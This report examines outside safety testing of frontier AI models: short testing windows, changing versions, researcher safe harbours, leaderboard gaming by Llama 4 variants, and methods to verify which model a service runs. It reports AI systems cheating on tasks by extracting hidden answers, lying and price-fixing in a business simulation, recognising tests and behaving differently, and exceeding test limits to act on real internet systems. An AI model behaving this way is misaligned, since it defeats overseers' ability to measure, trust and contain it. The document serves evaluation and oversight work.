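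The drawback is that the results come from several versions of the system instead of one. Suppose two testers work for twelve weeks and the developer changes the safeguards every week. In the earlier model, with r = 0.25, they would have a 0.25 percent chance of missing a given weakness if they spent all twelve weeks on one version. They have only one week with the final version, which raises the chance to 61 percent if earlier testing is ignored. The real chance is somewhere in between, because earlier testing still applies to the parts of the system that didn't change. To estimate it, an outsider would need to know what changed each week and how many hours the testers spent on each version.

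OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that reports on outside evaluations increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the resources available and the checks on the results. Its account of the 2025 work with AISI gives the period and the approximate number of reports, but does not list the versions with the hours spent on each.

Repairing safeguards need not prevent a developer from measuring them. AISI was also testing prototypes, which put no users at risk, so a developer can freeze one for a final search after the last repairs. A frozen copy of a live product could be used instead, if the developer can protect it from theft. Either option takes staff time and may delay a release, so a developer that mainly wants a better product has little reason to choose it unless someone asks for the evidence.

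### Legal protection and disclosure deadlines

People who test a released model without an invitation have fewer protections. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Uninvited testers could therefore lose access at any time, and they also risked a lawsuit.

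Researchers' fear of losing access biases the evidence. Longpre and colleagues report that it may lead them to choose milder subjects or delay their work. A shortage of published findings about the most dangerous uses could then mean either that the safeguards are good or that careful researchers avoided testing them.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow the company's disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* would protect their accounts from suspension. AISI had something like a technical safe harbour when OpenAI turned off account bans for its testers.

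One objection to protecting researchers' accounts is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or nonprofit organisations decide who gets a protected account, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would keep out most impostors, but might also exclude capable amateurs. The second leaves the decision with the company, and researchers lose testing time while they appeal. Neither option provides a version freeze, although Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous research often needs continual access to a model that doesn't change.

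The value of a safe harbour tied to disclosure rules depends on those rules. In ordinary software security, as Maillart and colleagues explain, researchers once published flaws outright to force companies to acknowledge and repair them. Researchers now usually give the company some time before publishing. Without a deadline, a company can postpone a repair indefinitely while the researcher stays silent. OpenAI's bounty terms include a non-disclosure agreement but no date after which testers may publish.

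Copying the software rule exactly would be risky, because publishing a jailbreak method after 90 days could help attackers even if the developer had acted promptly. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and the repair may stop only the reported variant. A safer rule would keep the method secret but let the tester publish after 90 days that she had found a universal jailbreak, which model version it worked on and whether it still worked after the repair. Other testers would then know that the repaired model was worth attacking again.

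## Outside testing of frontier models before release

Some developers also let outside organisations test a whole model, not only its safeguards, before release. The testers mostly look at what the model can do, such as carry out long software projects alone or help with a biological weapon, and whether it would work against its users. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring result, but it can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't have time to bring it out.

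AISI, CAISI and three private organisations do much of this work. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, Apollo Research looks for AI systems that deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology.

### How long the testers had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects published figures up to April 2026. A language model did the research, with spot checks and corrections, and miclchen advises readers to check the originals. An asterisk in the table marks figures that come only from this list, and a dash means the list doesn't identify the version. The other figures come from METR and from developers' *system cards*, which describe a new model and its tests.

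| Model and release date | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days, after 8 days with an earlier version | o1-preview before release |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week* | – |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR)* | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks* | First checkpoint on 10 July* |
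| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week* | Early snapshot* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks* | First checkpoint on 4 November* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days* | Preview snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days* | Two pre-release checkpoints* |

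CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, by miclchen's account, and another for Opus 4.6.

These figures measure different things. The two for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR's six days with o1-preview ran from a Tuesday to the following Monday, which is five working days counting both ends. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint 20 business days before the release, which matches the norm in European and industry rules, but it spent only three weeks on the work. The other tests in the table were shorter than that norm, or appear to have been in o3's case.

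The table is poor evidence of a trend, because miclchen could include only developers that publish how long outside testers had, and many don't. METR's time with OpenAI's models went up and then down. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between two releases ten weeks apart. After the second release, the blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers now got only days, which was not enough, and that even Anthropic was releasing models every month or two.

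METR has continued this work with newer models. The evaluations listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of its Mythos 5 generation and Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with its own conclusions about the models' ability to automate AI research. An outside tester's agreement is stronger evidence if the tester had enough time to find reasons to disagree.

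### Six days with o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, trained to think at length before answering. METR received an early version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI (2024) published the results in the model's system card three days later.

METR gave o1-preview a set of long tasks to complete in a virtual environment. METR first used a simple scaffold (the software around the model), and o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold to o1-preview, for example by having it choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

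A few days of work changed METR's finding on o1-preview from worse than the public models to level with the best of them. If METR's access had ended before it adapted the scaffold, its report would have made o1-preview look considerably weaker. This error is most likely with a new kind of model, because testers built their tools for earlier models.

METR could not finish the more important half of the job, which was to say how capable o1-preview might be at most. It gave three reasons for not setting an upper limit with any confidence:

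- the model's reasoning and planning looked strong;
- a small amount of work on the scaffold had improved the results substantially;
- many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

METR thought only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It believed its results were too low, and that more computing time per task or a little fine-tuning would raise them. The adapted agent made real progress on two of seven harder tasks based on AI research. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, but problems with the speed of OpenAI's connection made the comparison imprecise.

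METR's results support the claim that o1-preview was at least about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks. A decision to release a model requires an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI rated the risk from o1-preview's autonomy as low after its own tests. That rating may well have been right, but METR's work could neither confirm it nor give much reason to doubt it.

A few more weeks would have helped here more than in many other tests. METR had a list of failures that it thought it could fix, and it could have tried to fix them. If the scores had then stopped rising, an upper limit would have been much easier to defend, although someone could still invent a better scaffold after the release. The two governments' institutes were similarly cautious about the full o1 model that followed. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment at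 one point in time. (US AISI was CAISI's earlier name.)

### Testing a version that is about to change

OpenAI ran most of its own tests on a near-final version of o1-preview, and the final version was better at hacking. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final version solved 26.7 percent of hacking challenges written for high-school students, and the final version solved 43 percent. On professional challenges, the figure rose from 2.5 to 7.3 percent. OpenAI judged these scores still too low to matter, which seems fair. But a late change had nearly tripled the score on professional challenges, and an outsider who had tested only the near-final version could not have known about the increase.

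The search for jailbreaks had the same problem. OpenAI's human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of the model. OpenAI then replayed them on o1-preview, which generally resisted them better, but as with KataGo, this shows progress only against known attacks. In a harder test, automated attacks targeted requests that the model had at first refused, and o1-preview resisted them only 44 percent of the time.

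AISI tested whether a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the preview and mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected that AISI would find no sabotage in the final model either. This inference is reasonable, but AISI did not make it. The evidence is better for Opus 4.6, because AISI itself later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

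When the release date is fixed, a longer test generally has to start with an older version. In its own testing of Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and its *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task, on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. It then used quick automated tests to argue that the snapshot was as capable as the released model. That argument works if the automated tests detect the differences that would matter to an expert, and nobody can be sure they do without repeating some of the expert work.

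Anthropic also ran its automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score any of them reached. This is a cautious way to measure abilities, but it doesn't help much with the slow tests, because the final version is never scored on them.

A tester could get most of the benefit of both approaches by spending several weeks on an early checkpoint and then a few days on the final one, retesting whatever had changed. The developer would have to stop changing the model a few days before release and tell the tester what was different.

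### Apollo's withheld assessment

Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on the 26th, ten days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misalignment, meaning no sign that the model was pursuing harmful aims of its own. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested.

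Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a summary that Apollo helped to write. The summary ends with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence that the model is or isn't aligned.

Apollo had reason to be this cautious about finding no misalignment, because a misaligned model would probably have produced the same result. Suppose Apollo initially put the chance that the model was badly misaligned at 10 percent, and thought that such a model would recognise the test and behave well 95 percent of the time. A clean result would then lower Apollo's estimate only to about 9.5 percent.

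Repeating the same tests for another month wouldn't have helped much, because the model could have recognised them each time. Apollo needed time to build new tests that the model would treat as real work, or some way to find out how it behaved when it didn't recognise a test. The rate of discovery in the earlier calculation would have stayed close to zero until those tests existed.

AISI had only three working days with an early snapshot of the same model but still reported results. One likely reason is that it already had its tests, so it could spend almost all of that time running them. It had run similar tests on Opus 4.5 in November. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the method, in which the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research.

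Some of AISI's findings needed no more time than that. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26 percent of interactions, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.5, and a difference that large shows up quickly. The finding of no sabotage is much weaker because, as AISI warned, a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of not getting caught.

AISI also had Apollo's problem, though less obviously. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. So the model was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less. Apollo saw the model mention tests often, perhaps because its scenarios were less realistic or because Apollo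 tested a different checkpoint.

A third outside tester, Andon Labs, found bad behaviour without looking for it while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model lied to suppliers, tried to fix prices with competitors and told a customer that a refund was coming when it hadn't sent one. Its instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, which makes the behaviour less surprising. But the finding shows that the behaviour can occur, and that holds however long Andon Labs had for testing.

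### What one more day can do to a result

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 included a trial in which experts with doctorates used the model to help them write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had also run the trial with earlier models, but gave participants different amounts of time.

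| Model helping the experts | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The scores rose with the number of days each group had, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the differences. With only three groups, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra day, so the lower score with Opus 4.6 doesn't establish that it was less helpful than the model it replaced.

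In this case the doubt didn't change the conclusion, because the average of 6.6 critical failures was well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have worried. The limit in previous rounds was 4.5, but Anthropic lowered it after consulting experts. The Opus 4.5 group was only 1.1 failures above the old limit, so another day or two might have brought it below.

Anthropic reports that time pressure also led its staff to use Opus 4.6 to find and fix faults in the software that was testing it. A model with bad intentions could have used this work to improve its own results. Anthropic doesn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, since it found no evidence of such intentions, but it expects the problem to grow if teams accept code changes they don't fully understand.

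### Information from the developer

Testers can make better use of a short window if the developer tells them more about the model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave METR some technical information and some of its own test results, and METR called its evaluations preliminary. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Without such help, a tester would have to rule out misleading measurements and deliberate underperformance by experiment, which could easily take weeks.

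OpenAI gave METR broader access for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its usual restrictions), the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR doesn't say how long it had access, but all the other terms were better than those it had for o1-preview. It still couldn't produce a reliable measurement.

METR was trying to estimate Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

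- as failure, about 11 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40);
- left out, 71 hours (13 to 11,400);
- as success, more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, but it based this partly on test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress, so the conclusion is only partly independent of OpenAI. METR suspects that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats. With enough time, METR could have varied the wording or closed the loopholes, but new long tasks are slow to build, and the next model may find new loopholes.

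METR was reassured by how easy Sol's bad behaviour was to see, because OpenAI would presumably also notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no ordinary test before release could settle whether it had, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More testing time on the usual terms wouldn't provide that access.

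### Who decides what testers can publish

METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had worked under the same condition on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

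But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on information it had shared privately, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Such a right matters most when a company uses it to stop critical reports, because the published ones then look better on average than the full set would have, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

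METR does not accept payment for these evaluations, though developers provide access and computing. This removes the conflict of interest that payment would create, but a tester who annoys a developer may still be denied the next model. Only a fixed right to access would help with that second conflict, although a fixed right to publish would help with the one created by payment.

### Why the windows are short

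The strongest reason to keep outside testing short is probably the release date. If a company releases a model every month or two, a window of 20 business days takes up about half or more of the time between releases. Developers are often still training the model for part of that period, so they may have no final version to hand over until a few days before the launch. A delay also costs sales and lets competitors get ahead.

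Leaks are another concern, because an unreleased model is valuable commercial information. The details that make a short test more useful, such as unedited reasoning, are among the most sensitive. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details without the recipients passing them on. But the risk of a leak depends more on who has access than on how long they have it. Once a company has trusted a tester with a model for three days, another two weeks of access probably adds little risk.

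Outside tests also take staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer technical questions and keep the model running reliably for outsiders while colleagues are still changing the systems around it. METR's trouble with the speed of o1-preview is an example of this going badly. Much of the work comes at the start, so doubling the testing window shouldn't double it.

Developers can also point out that testing can continue after release. Later tests use the version the public has, there is no deadline, and far more people can take part. METR has tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. For a minor update to a model testers already know well, testing after release may be enough.

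Testing a model after release is a poor substitute for testing it beforehand when the worry is a serious new ability. The public version normally has its safeguards switched on, so testers can't easily measure what the model could do without them, and they find any dangerous ability only after people have begun to use the model. The company can still repair or withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own computers, but not once it has published the weights.

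### After tested models reached outside systems

In late July and early August 2026, two outside testers, AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that models had gone beyond the limits of their cybersecurity tests and interacted with real systems on the internet (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure their underlying ability. It told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error left it connected.

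*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and AISI then contained it within about an hour.

The incidents were a failure of containment, but they also showed, as the planned tests had not, that these models would sometimes exceed their instructions in pursuit of a goal when the consequences were real. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and gave the recent incidents as the reason for its greater uncertainty.

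The terms for testers began to change within weeks. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to its testing environment. Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, covering:

- how it identifies the riskier evaluations and agrees on their scope;
- how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards;
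- what it expects testers to do about isolation, passwords and other credentials, and monitoring;
- when a test must stop, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

These precautions are sensible, because people whose systems have nothing to do with a test shouldn't bear its risks, but they could make the results less informative. AISI had enabled internet access to make its test realistic, and a model without it will probably look less capable than it would be if an attacker used it. Testers could build a convincing imitation of the internet instead, but that would take time, as would any new checks on isolation and credentials. If a developer requires all this and still allows only a week, the testers may have just a day or two left for the test itself.

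In September, Ticong relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Neither side has publicly explained the decision, so it's unclear whether the July incidents led to it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations doesn't seem to explain it, because Mythos 5 was restricted in the same way and AISI was able to test that model.

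In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, though Anthropic cautions that the simulations don't predict behaviour in the real world. AISI had already tested Mythos 5 itself, so it could have repeated that test on Mythos 5.1, with better containment, to check the improvement independently.

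AISI can presumably test Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the cybersecurity work that Mythos 5.1 allows, so if Fable 5.1 behaved well in AISI's test, the blocks might be the reason.

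## Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and the identity of the tested model

AISI would at least know that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are different products. In April 2025, people who saw a score for Meta's Llama 4 could easily miss that the score was for a different version from the one they could download.

The score came from LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena and now as Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. Voters pick the answer they prefer and don't try to make a model fail, so the test isn't adversarial and a high rating is no evidence that a model is hard to break. The case matters because Meta published a result for one version while releasing another, which could also happen with a red team's report.

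### The two Mavericks

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praises Maverick's performance relative to its cost and, in the same sentence, gives an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Meta therefore disclosed that the scored version was different from the released model, but didn't explain the difference.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. LMArena responded that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted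 answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder points out that scores on the leaderboard often differ very little, so a gap of thirty places may reflect only a small difference in score.

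Meta had some defence, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality on early implementations that needed fixing. Such faults may explain some of the complaints, but the tested and released versions did differ. In an interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning.

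Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

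### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had tried other versions besides the experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on LMArena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on its leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

A rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. A developer who tests N equally good variants and keeps the highest rating will tend to keep a lucky one. If the ratings are r₁, …, r_N, the expected value of max(r₁, …, r_N) is greater than the expected value of any single rating.

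Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* is right that the two scores are statistically compatible. But a developer allowed to drop one score would publish 1069. With margins of that size, the higher of two identical copies' scores would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points.

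LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. This is plausible if the effect is only luck, since more votes mean smaller margins of error. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena fairly objects that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Without the scores of Meta's 27 variants, outsiders can't work out how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

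New votes remove the luck but leave any real difference in how well the variants please voters. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. That's reasonable if the developer then releases the model it picked. With Maverick, new votes would only have measured the unreleased version more accurately.

LMArena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. The experimental Maverick had been an exception. The response disappointed Willison because it didn't address developers' freedom to enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

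Selection could distort an adversarial test even more, since the published result may be a simple pass. Suppose 27 variants all share a weakness, and the developer gives each one to a new pair of testers for four weeks. In the earlier tester-weeks model, each pair has a 14 percent chance of missing the weakness. The chance that at least one variant passes is 1 − 0.86^27, or 98 percent. A reader who sees only that pass learns almost nothing from it, and can't know this without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

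Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow multiple private variants with no fixed limit. A score from private testing now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer who wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.

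The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers to choose a system prompt for their public models. The current rules omit that sentence. Both a version freeze and a promise that the model is identical should cover the system prompt as well as the weights.

With Llama 4, anyone with suitable hardware could check such a promise by running the released weights. This is harder when the developer keeps the weights private, as Meta did with Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

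### How a tester can check which model answered

The tester in the first section can't directly see whether the company's assistant stays the same or whether the public gets the version she tested, but several methods can help her check.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model name | Changes the developer chooses to mark | Changes under the same name |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | A different model, and often compression or retraining | Occasional substitutions, and changes that don't affect the chosen prompts |
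| Cryptographic hash | Any change to a file | Whether that file produced the answers |
| Secure hardware | Any change to the software and weights it protects | Changes elsewhere, such as in a separate filter |
| Copy lodged with a third party | Differences between the old version and the current one | A wrong copy handed over at the start |

Dated model names let a report specify a version, but their accuracy depends on the developer's honesty and care. Even with open models, whose names refer to published weights, the service behind the name can change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial services over more than four months, which revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to services running open models. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added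 that it made changes regularly.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much in identifying it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only their family name and developer. They did not reliably give their size or say whether they had been compressed, and a system prompt could often make them name the wrong developer.

**Comparing outputs** works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model:

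1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, and collect about ten continuations of each from a trusted copy of the model and from the service.
2. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Add the average count for pairs from the trusted copy to the average for pairs from the service, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
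4. Shuffle the two sets together many times and recalculate. If the real result is higher than about 95 percent of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

If pairs from the same source match in 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match in 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the models are identical, the result should be close to zero.

In simulations where the model was compressed or watermarked, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent. It also detected a little extra training on code, even with prompts unrelated to code. That's encouraging for testers who want to detect repairs, since developers often repair a model by retraining it. Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

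A dishonest provider can still evade the test quite easily. Cai and colleagues found that when a service used a compressed model for only 20 percent of its answers, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, therefore warns that passing the test does not prove that a service runs the model it claims to.

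A test can also indicate that a model was substituted when it wasn't. An honest provider may use different settings or software from the tester's, so *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing a service with a single reference set-up confuses legitimate choices with substitution. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) mostly ignores such choices. It flagged a different underlying model 78 percent of the time but a small change of temperature only 8 percent of the time. That suits a customer who wants the model she paid for, but it may not suit a safety tester, because a change of temperature can alter how often a particular attack works.

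Most of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the model is closed. But Gao and colleagues point out that a tester can compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones. She could collect samples on the first day, on the last day and after release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that makes frequent checks cheaper. It uses prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so a slight change in the model visibly changes the answers. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs.

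She should choose some prompts close to the subject of her test, because a new filter that blocks only requests for viruses wouldn't affect continuations of Wikipedia articles.

*Log probabilities*, the model's scores for possible next tokens, can reveal changes to the model that are too subtle to see in its text. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone, but a provider can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI's service gave scores for up to 20 tokens at each step and Anthropic's gave none. Outside auditors of commercial services typically see only a fixed user interface, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes.

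**A cryptographic hash** is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file almost certainly produces a different string, and it's practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of the weights before the test can't later pass off different weights as the tested ones to anyone who can examine the file. The hash should also cover the system prompt, filters and settings. It doesn't show how much two versions differ, because a trivial edit and a month of training both change it completely.

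**Secure hardware** can show that the model with the published hash produced the answers. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The processor measures the software and weights it loads there and signs the result. The tester then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, it produced about 3 percent less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15 percent less with one. The tester still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and software that outsiders can inspect. The public service would also need to provide the same signed measurement for the tester to know that the developer had released the version she tested.

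### Inspection without a copy

A tester with her own copy of the weights wouldn't need most of these methods, because the developer couldn't change or withdraw it.

The demand for deeper access is growing, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, presents evidence from experiments that ordinary access wouldn't allow. In one, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Anthropic also examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model mentioned.

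Apollo Research therefore asks for access to unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and internal states. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, they should get access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 result is a good reason to want them. Apollo withheld its assessment of Opus 4.6 because of this problem.

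None of these requests requires the weights to leave the developer. Apollo suggests that sensitive work could take place in isolated environments.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also support outside testing but concentrate on its dangers. Their paper, which the British defence think tank RUSI published with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information to do their work. It lists seven risks:

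- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks or other ways past its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- compromised login credentials;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against each risk, and recommend controls such as giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. These are sensible precautions against theft, since access that continues after the evaluation is a security risk, but a tester who wants to try a new attack next year needs that continued access.

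The case against giving out copies of the weights is strong. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its external filters and try to train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy. The risk grows with the number of holders. If each has an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one of five will is about 10 percent. The arbiter who kept reference copies of a chess program didn't face this problem, because a leak would mostly have hurt its makers' sales. Secrecy loses commercial value as better models appear, but an old model could still be dangerous if misused.

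Testers can inspect weights without holding them in at least three ways:

- *On the developer's computers.* Testers run their own experiments in an isolated environment, and the developer checks that only agreed results leave it. This adds little risk of theft, but the testers need a hash or signed measurement to know which version they have.
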